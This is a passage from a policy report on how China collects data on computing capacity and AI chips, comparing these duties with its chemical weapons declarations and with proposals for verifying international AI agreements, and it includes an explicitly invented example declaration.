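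China Daily reported in August 2025 that the national platform included sub-platforms from 10 provinces and municipalities. By September 2026, according to Xinhua, it had connected those of all 31 regions and collected billions of monitoring records. However, a connected provincial platform does not necessarily cover every centre in the province. CCTV reported the same month that MIIT's new five-year plan for the industry calls for deeper automated monitoring, which suggests the ministry sees more to do.

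Other schemes collect similar information from companies that volunteer it. Shanghai invited computing suppliers to join its city platform by 15 June 2026. Those that join must connect their computing resources and report the type and size of those resources (Shanghai Data Bureau and Shanghai Communications Administration, 2026). MIIT's *算力互联互通行动计划* (2025) aims to link the "public" computing capacity of leading companies by 2026 and most such capacity nationwide by 2028. Resources connected to this network get unique identifier codes, which could help avoid counting the same capacity twice. A company that keeps its whole cluster for its own use has no obvious reason to take part.

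### Electricity

Developers of large new centres must also pass an energy review before construction starts. The NDRC's 2023 rules required a separate review for any project expected to use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours a year. That is an average load of about 570 kilowatts, so even a fairly small AI centre would need one. Officials can stop work on a project that has not passed. The review gives them an early record of a centre's location, owner and expected power use.

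Officials also inspect centres that are already running. In May 2026 MIIT listed computing facilities alongside steel and cement in its annual energy inspection plan, according to Dialogue Earth's *China calls for supervision of energy use and emissions in AI infrastructure*. In Shanghai, inspectors check facilities with more than 800 standard racks against mandatory energy consumption limits, under the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026). At 2.5 kilowatts a rack, 800 racks could power about 1,600 H200s. MIIT's manual for data-centre inspections, *数据中心能效专项监察工作手册* (2024), has the company check itself first and bases the PUE on measured electricity use.

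These records could help officials find missing centres. A company can leave chips off a survey form, but it still has to buy the power to run them. Electricity use is a rough guide, though, because officials can't tell from it whether a centre runs AI chips or ordinary servers. Computing facilities of all kinds used 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, about 1.6% of China's total, according to China Electronics News (2026).

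### Permission to buy chips

In 2026, according to press reports based mostly on unnamed sources, officials also began asking companies about some chips before the companies bought them. The government does not seem to have published the instructions.

In July, officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they explained how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Moon (2026) reported in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* that the two companies had received 10,000 each by August. In September, MIIT asked companies to report their plans to buy another Nvidia chip, the RTX PRO 5500, according to AsiaOne's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). Reuters could not verify that report.

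The government can enforce these requests without fines, by refusing the purchase, which is a much stronger threat to a company short of chips than a fine of 30,000 yuan.

But a purchase plan is a poor measure of capacity. *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese companies ordered more than 3 million of the cards and that Nvidia may deliver only 5 to 10% of them, or about 150,000 to 300,000. At that rate, if officials counted orders as capacity, their total would be at least ten times the number of cards delivered.

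In November 2025, Reuters reported that officials had ordered data centres built with state money to use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign ones. Officials can't enforce such an order without knowing which chips are in each centre. The survey question about the share of Chinese chips would help, but a centre that has kept its foreign chips has a reason to lie in its answer.

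### Registering algorithms and chatbots

China's largest private technology companies already file information with another regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to register them within ten working days of launch. The CAC's first public list, in August 2022, had 30 algorithms, including some from Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent. Since August 2023, public generative AI services that could have the same kind of influence have also had to register and undergo a security assessment. The CAC counted 302 registered generative AI services by the end of 2024.

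This is good evidence that private ownership and political influence don't exempt these companies from filing. They also have a strong reason to comply, because they need registration to offer a chatbot to the public.

But the filings mainly cover content and safety. Under the 2022 rules, providers must give their name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment, but the rules don't mention chips or the location of a cluster. Developers registering a large language model reportedly do have to give information about the computing resources used in training, so the CAC may have some figures for public chatbots. But developers file around the time of launch, when training is mostly over, and companies don't have to register models they keep for internal use.

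### The duties compared

| Duty | Who reports | What | To whom and when | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms licence report | Sellers of hosting and cloud services | Business, network changes, security | Licensing office, every first quarter | 5,000–30,000 yuan for false reports; public list for not filing | Licence condition |
| MIIT survey for 2024 | Centres above 100 standard racks | Register entry and updated figures | MIIT's platform, by January 2025 in Shanghai | None named | Official notice |
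| Joint survey of 2025 | Telecoms, cloud and computing companies | Racks, chip numbers, Chinese share, PUE, investment | Local officials, once, in April 2025 | "Accountability", but no fine named | Official notice |
| Automated monitoring | Regions and key computing companies | Data on computing resources | MIIT's platform, automatically | None reported | Official notice |
| Energy review | Developers of large new centres | Expected energy use | NDRC or local officials, before construction | Order to stop work | Law |
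| Energy inspection | Selected centres | Electricity use, PUE, equipment | Industry officials, under a yearly plan | Orders to improve; closure in serious cases | Law |
| Chip purchases | Buyers of certain Nvidia chips | Number wanted and, for H200s, the reason | MIIT or other officials, before buying | Refusal | Unpublished instruction |
| City and national platforms | Suppliers that join | Type and size of resources | Platform operator, while connected | None named | Voluntary |
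| Algorithm and AI registration | Influential services open to the public | Service, algorithm, self-assessment | CAC, around launch | Loss of registration; 10,000–100,000 yuan in serious cases | Regulation |

### What operators do not have to report

None of these duties appears to require a compute operator to report regularly what it uses a cluster for or how much computation each training run takes. A company has to give a reason when it asks for H200s, but the reports mention no later check that it used them for that purpose.

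Suppose a company has 10,000 H200s. If it trains one model on all of them for 30 days, at 40% of their rated speed, it performs about 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. If it instead spends the month answering chatbot questions, it would report the same racks, chips and PUE on its survey form. To tell the two uses apart, officials would need records of the jobs that ran on the cluster.

The survey's figure for racks in use doesn't help much either, because it shows how many racks contain equipment, not how heavily that equipment is used. A centre could have every rack full and most of its chips idle. Automated monitoring could measure use if it tracks activity as well as installed capacity, but MIIT's public statements are vague about whether it does.

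The surveys also count centres, not the companies that use them. A developer could rent 5,000 chips from each of four providers, and all four could report honestly without anyone recording that one customer controlled 20,000. Officials would have to combine the providers' customer records to find out.

A national total built from surveys like Shanghai's, which covered only centres in the city, would also leave out clusters that Chinese companies run in other countries. The United States has licensed Chinese companies to buy up to 100,000 H200 chips each, but most of these chips must stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

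### Problems with the official figures

The government admits that its figures have been poor. When Xinhua announced the national monitoring system in September 2026, it listed unclear totals and slow monitoring among the problems the system was meant to solve. MIIT had by then run a survey with a threshold of only 100 racks, so a low threshold evidently wasn't enough to produce good figures.

Idle centres are the best-known problem. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025, citing Chinese media, that up to 80% of the country's newly built computing resources were unused. Many investors had built centres during the rush that followed ChatGPT and then couldn't find customers. The unused share may be much lower now, since Chinese labs were struggling to find enough computing power by July 2026, according to The Straits Times. But *智能算力服务研究报告(2026年)*, an April report by a research academy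 under MIIT, still described mismatches between supply and demand as a growing constraint on the industry. Some centres probably have the wrong chips for customers' work or are too far away.

An idle centre still adds its full rated speed to the national total. Operators and local governments may also want to report high capacity, because it can attract customers, subsidies and political credit. In chemicals, the main worry is that companies will declare too little to avoid inspection. Official computing figures could be wrong in both directions, because some centres may exaggerate their capacity while others hide foreign chips they aren't supposed to have.

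It is hard to estimate how many centres are missing altogether, because there doesn't seem to be a public count of those that failed to register. There also doesn't seem to be a published penalty against a company for giving false figures in a computing survey.

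## Whether the chemical record carries over to compute operators

The argument from chemicals to computing is that China could compel compute operators to declare their capacity. China already compels thousands of chemical plants to report their activity every year, and the ministry that collects the reports, MIIT, also oversees computing.

Both premises are roughly true, but they support less than they seem to.

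China declared 1,425 industrial facilities in 2015, so "thousands" is a little high, though more companies than that may report to MIIT because the legal duty has no minimum tonnage. State, private and foreign-owned companies all have to file, and China sends the results to The Hague on time. But most of these companies have little to lose by reporting, and many need a licence from the same ministry. There is also no good estimate of how many plants never file. The record therefore shows that China can get yearly figures from over a thousand companies that mostly don't mind giving them, but it is weaker evidence about companies with something to hide.

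MIIT's responsibility for both chemical declarations and computing is of limited help. The office that compiles the chemical declarations is in the ministry's production safety department and specializes in chemicals. MIIT also shares responsibility for computing with the state planning agency, the internet regulator and the National Data Administration.

The two systems have more in common at the local level. Shanghai's Commission of Economy and Informatization sets the city's fines for false chemical data and also sent out both computing surveys in early 2025. An order to declare AI chips would probably go through the same provincial and city departments, which already know how to get companies to submit forms. They would also bring their main weakness, which is difficulty finding small companies that haven't come forward.

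### Collecting figures and sharing them

Whether China could compel a declaration depends on who would receive it. Collecting figures for its own use requires ability and will, but giving them to foreigners and letting inspectors check them requires a further political decision.

China can almost certainly collect the figures, and the computing surveys show this more directly than the chemical record does. The chemical record mainly adds evidence that the government can keep a system going for decades. A yearly declaration needs stable definitions, trained staff at each company and a way to correct mistakes, none of which a five-day survey provides. These took more than two decades to develop in the chemical industry. The first few years of compute declarations would probably contain many errors too.

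The government also wants the computing figures, which it uses to match supply with demand, limit energy use and replace foreign chips. It had much less domestic use for the chemical figures, which it began to collect because of the treaty. However, none of its aims for computing requires it to know the size of a company's training runs, which many proposed AI agreements would limit.

The chemical record is the most relevant evidence available on China's willingness to share information with foreigners. China has let foreign inspectors into civilian plants more than 540 times, and its rules require private companies to answer the inspectors' questions. The government evidently does not object in principle to foreigners checking a private company's records.

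China accepted OPCW inspections on favourable terms. Every treaty member faces the same rules and gets trade benefits. The treaty also limits most kinds of inspection and protects companies' recipes. Most of the plants make products of little strategic importance. China's willingness to show inspectors a weedkiller plant is therefore weak evidence of whether it would open the clusters that train its best AI models to inspection.

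The order of events was different too. China promised other countries its chemical figures before it began to collect them, but it is already collecting computing figures and has not promised them to anyone.

### What proposals for AI agreements take from the Convention

Researchers who design AI agreements have borrowed mostly from nuclear arms control, but several also use the Convention. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) borrows a great deal from it in proposing a "Compute Pause Button", a system for preventing training runs above a set size. Like the Convention, the system would have declarations of facilities, on-site audits and challenge inspections. The paper also compares AI chips with chemical precursors, because a government can control both before anyone makes the dangerous product.

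They overstate the OPCW's effectiveness, though, when they write that its checks make it difficult for a state to hide a chemical weapons programme. Syria kept weapons hidden despite those checks, and no member has ever requested a challenge inspection, so that part of the model is untested.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. These methods, like the OPCW's, aim to check that declarations are correct and complete. The paper separates owning a cluster from using it. A declaration of ownership resembles a chemical declaration of capacity, but a declaration of use would cover the AI model, its training data and its code, which is more like asking a chemical company for its recipe. Operators would therefore give this information only to secure hardware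 that runs agreed tests and releases the results.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks, each of which could in principle work alone:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence.

They treat inspections for hidden clusters as only a supplement, because inspectors would struggle to find a well-concealed site. The whistleblower programmes would have to depart from OPCW practice, in which government representatives sit in on inspectors' interviews, because their presence would discourage anyone from reporting a violation.

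*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for an agreement led by the United States and China. Each member would submit a register of its clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The paper cites the 1998 American law that implemented the Convention as precedent that a government can bind private companies in this way. For China, its own 1995 regulations would be a more useful precedent.

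Their draft handles challenge inspections differently from the Convention. Under the draft's Article III, these inspections need the approval of an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, which must make its proactive decisions by consensus. Read by itself, the article would let either country block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Convention, China would need the votes of 31 other governments to block one.

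The three proposals cover very different numbers of sites. The usual unit is the H100, an Nvidia chip with about the same rated speed as the H200.

| Proposal | Size that matters | What members or companies declare | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | As examples, a cluster of about 100,000 H100s or a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> calculations | Data centres; each advanced chip's owner, location and purpose | Routine audits, surprise visits and challenge inspections |
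| Baker and colleagues | Thousands of high-end chips, used for several months | Ownership and use of clusters | Six layers of checks, with visits to suspected sites as a supplement |
| Scher and colleagues | More than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 | Location, type, number, serial numbers and connections of chips | Continuous checks on site, plus challenge inspections |

MIIT's survey for 2024 had a threshold equal to about 200 H200s. That is low enough for what Baker and colleagues have in mind, but more than ten times too high for the draft treaty.

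*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including these three. Seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections, but only five would have anyone report how they use their computing. The comparison does not settle how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home. The OPCW's scientific advisers have suggested visits to national authorities for chemicals, and such visits could help here too.

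Recent technical work mostly helps with clusters that inspectors already know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes checking a whole cluster at its connection to the outside world instead of at every chip, but does not cover undeclared computing. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the technical methods a treaty would need most are the least developed. Those built into chips might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread.

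An agreement in the next few years would therefore depend heavily on physical inspections. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argued in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that such inspections could often substitute for missing technology. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes on-site inspection as an established but invasive method.

### A declaration for an invented operator

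A worked example, with an invented operator, figures and rules, shows how far the chemical forms would fit a compute operator. Under these rules, a company must declare any cluster of at least 200 H100-equivalents, and inspectors may routinely visit those of at least 2,000. The inspection threshold is ten times the declaration threshold, as in Schedule 2.

The operator has three clusters of H200s. Cluster A, in Inner Mongolia, trains the company's own models. Cluster B, in Jiangsu, is for rent. Cluster C takes up part of another company's data centre in Shanghai and runs a chatbot. This is the declaration for 2026:

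| Entry | A | B | C | Chemical counterpart | Could an inspector check it on site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner and address | Operator, Inner Mongolia | Operator, Jiangsu | Operator, in a shared building in Shanghai | Owner and address | Yes |
| Chips on 1 January | 8,000 | 3,800 | 600 | Opening stock | Only from records |
| Chips bought | 4,500 | 0 | 0 | Purchases | Only from records |
| Chips moved between sites | −200 | +200 | 0 | Transfers | Yes, by comparing A with B |
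| Chips scrapped | 300 | 0 | 0 | Waste | Only from records |
| Chips on 31 December | 12,000 | 4,000 | 600 | Closing stock | Yes, by sampling |
| Rated speed, EFLOPS | 11.9 | 4.0 | 0.6 | Production capacity | Yes, from the number and model of chips |
| Electricity, million kWh | 105 | 33 | 7 | None | Yes at A and B; harder at C, which shares its building |
| Chip-hours used, million | 70 | 20 | 4 | Quantity produced | Roughly, from logs and electricity |
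| Main use | Training | Rental | Chatbot | Product code | Not reliably |
| Largest training run, calculations | 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Not known | None | Quantity of one chemical | No |
| Customers' lines of business | None | Finance, cars, software | None | Customers' lines of business | Partly, from contracts |

The entries on capacity are the easiest to check, and may be easier to check than a chemical plant's. Cluster A has 1,500 servers with eight chips each. If 5% of the servers were not as declared, an inspector who opened 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) similarly suggests limiting inspections to randomly chosen chips or racks to protect trade secrets.

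The inspector could also do the equivalent of a mass balance. Cluster A began with 8,000 chips. The company bought 4,500 more for it, sent 200 to cluster B and scrapped 300, which leaves 12,000. If invoices showed that the company had bought 6,000, the inspector would ask where the other 1,500 went. As in a chemical plant, this works only if the company shows the inspector all its invoices.

The entries on use are much harder to check. Electricity is a rough check, because a cluster that drew full power all year was clearly not idle. But suppose the inspector could confirm cluster A's chip-hours only to within 10%. The margin would be 7 million chip-hours, enough for about 10<sup>25</sup> calculations at 40% of the chips' rated speed. The company could hide a training run as large as the example limit that Al Ramiah and colleagues cite, and the declaration would still look right.

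The operator doesn't know what its customers run on cluster B, so it can't report their training runs. Inspectors would never routinely visit cluster C, even though its chips could contribute to a larger run elsewhere.

The plans for 2027 would look like this:

| Entry | A | B | C | Could an inspector check it on site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips expected on 31 December | 20,000 | 4,600 | 0 | Only after they arrive |
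| Changes during the year | 8,000 added from June to August | 600 arrive from C in March | Closes in March | Only afterwards |
| Power connection needed | 30 MW | 7.5 MW | None | Yes |
| Main use | Training | Rental | None | No |
| Largest planned training run, calculations | 8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, from September | Not known | None | No |

An inspector who visited cluster A in April could see whether it had room, cooling and power for 8,000 more chips. That would show whether the plan was realistic, but not what the company would do with the chips.

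The chemical calendar would also be too slow, because companies file their plans about five months before the year begins. If China's computing capacity kept growing as fast as it did in the year to June 2026, it would more than quadruple between August 2026, when this operator would file, and the end of 2027. Updates every 90 days, as in the draft treaty, would make more sense than a yearly forecast.

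### What would be easier than in chemicals

China has far fewer large computing clusters than chemical plants. Even if all of its official AI computing capacity in June 2026 were in clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents, there would be only about 220. At the OPCW's current rate of inspections in China, inspectors could visit them all in under seven years, compared with 43 years for the chemical plants.

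This advantage depends on a high threshold and may not last. With a threshold of 16 chips, the same capacity could be spread across as many as 138,000 clusters. At the recent growth rate, the maximum number of large clusters would rise from 220 to about 600 within a year.

Large clusters are also hard to hide. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s), mainly from their cooling equipment. An undeclared plant making 300 tonnes of solvent has no comparable feature to set it apart from other small factories. Outsiders would therefore be much more likely to notice if China's list omitted a large cluster than if it omitted such a plant.

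However, the estimate is based on a single public analysis and on owners who aren't trying to hide. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 of the chips fit in a shipping container. Power records have similar limits because factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw a steady load all day. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a state could conceivably conceal even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding one near the upper end of that range would be difficult.

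China's energy review for new data centres would help too. It covers centres the size of roughly 400 H200s or larger, so large computing centres have no exemption like the one for ordinary organic chemical plants, and officials could compare the declarations with a list of approved projects. The list would go out of date, though, because operators replace their chips every few years and can fill an old building with faster ones without starting a new project.

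Chips are easier to track than chemicals because each chip can carry a serial number, while one tonne of phosphorus trichloride looks like any other. A few companies make most advanced chips and their memory, so their sales records could provide a second source of figures. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China without identifying the owner. Sales records will become less useful for China as its own chipmakers grow, unless those chipmakers report too.

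### What would be harder

Computing work can move between sites and leaves little behind. An inspector who samples a reactor may find traces of something the plant made earlier, but a finished training run leaves logs and a model, which the operator can delete or copy elsewhere. Companies can also split a training run into smaller ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a calculation that a developer could have disguised the training of an earlier model, BLOOM, as 58 separate runs.

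Splitting a training run between four providers is a serious problem for a rule about training, but a much smaller one for a declaration of capacity, because it doesn't change how many chips each provider has. If governments mainly want to know how much computing power China has and where it is, they can do without the entries that an inspector can't check.

Smuggling creates a problem even for declarations of capacity. *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (PBS News, 2026) reports that Huang admitted at a hearing on 3 December that he now believes people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that the smuggled computers are going to China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with US export controls.

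Suppose 1,000 of cluster A's chips had come through an intermediary in Southeast Asia. Reporting them to MIIT might be fairly safe, because the purchase would have broken American rules but not necessarily Chinese ones. Reporting their serial numbers to an international body would be much riskier, because American officials could trace the seller, close the route and perhaps punish the operator. The operator would want to leave the chips out of its declaration, and the Chinese government might prefer that too. Few chemical companies have such a strong reason to hide part of their stock, or a government with a reason to help them.

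Comparing trade figures wouldn't help much either, because smugglers avoid both countries' records or falsify them.

Negotiators could reduce the problem by asking only for each site's total rated speed, with no serial numbers or countries of origin. But that would make it harder for inspectors to notice an operator moving the same chips from site to site ahead of them. Alternatively, the United States could promise not to use the declarations to enforce its export controls. That would amount to an amnesty for smuggled chips, which seems unlikely while senators are demanding tighter controls. This difference between chemicals and computing probably weakens the comparison more than any other.

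Large clusters also have more military value than most declared chemical plants. The same chips can run a chatbot or analyse intelligence, and a foreign inspector might learn something useful about either. It is somewhat reassuring that China already admits inspectors to a military chemical laboratory under Convention rules that protect secrets. Scher and colleagues would similarly allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. But a government could then label its most important clusters sensitive, and those are the ones other countries would most want to check.

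Revealing cluster locations may be less of an obstacle. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases, even though the lists could have helped an attacker choose targets.

Also, no treaty obliges China to share information about its computing capacity. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and propose building up to it through smaller steps. China's experience with chemicals suggests that domestic preparation can start before a treaty comes into force. But China had already signed the Convention when it wrote its regulations, so it knew what it would have to declare. A government that designs a compute register today can only guess which chips, thresholds and uses a future agreement would cover.

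Finally, China and the OPCW have had almost three decades to get used to working together, while computing has no such history. That need not rule out inspections. Scher and colleagues note that START I, the nuclear weapons treaty the American and Soviet governments agreed to in 1991, led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. But it took a long time to get there. Belfield describes how Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up earlier agreements, and how those of the early 1970s relied on satellites and intelligence instead. He proposes trial audits of data centres, which would let both sides practise before much depended on the results.

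American companies could also object. According to Belfield, the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because it feared losing trade secrets. China would probably not open its data centres unless the United States did the same, and American AI companies would have at least as much to protect.
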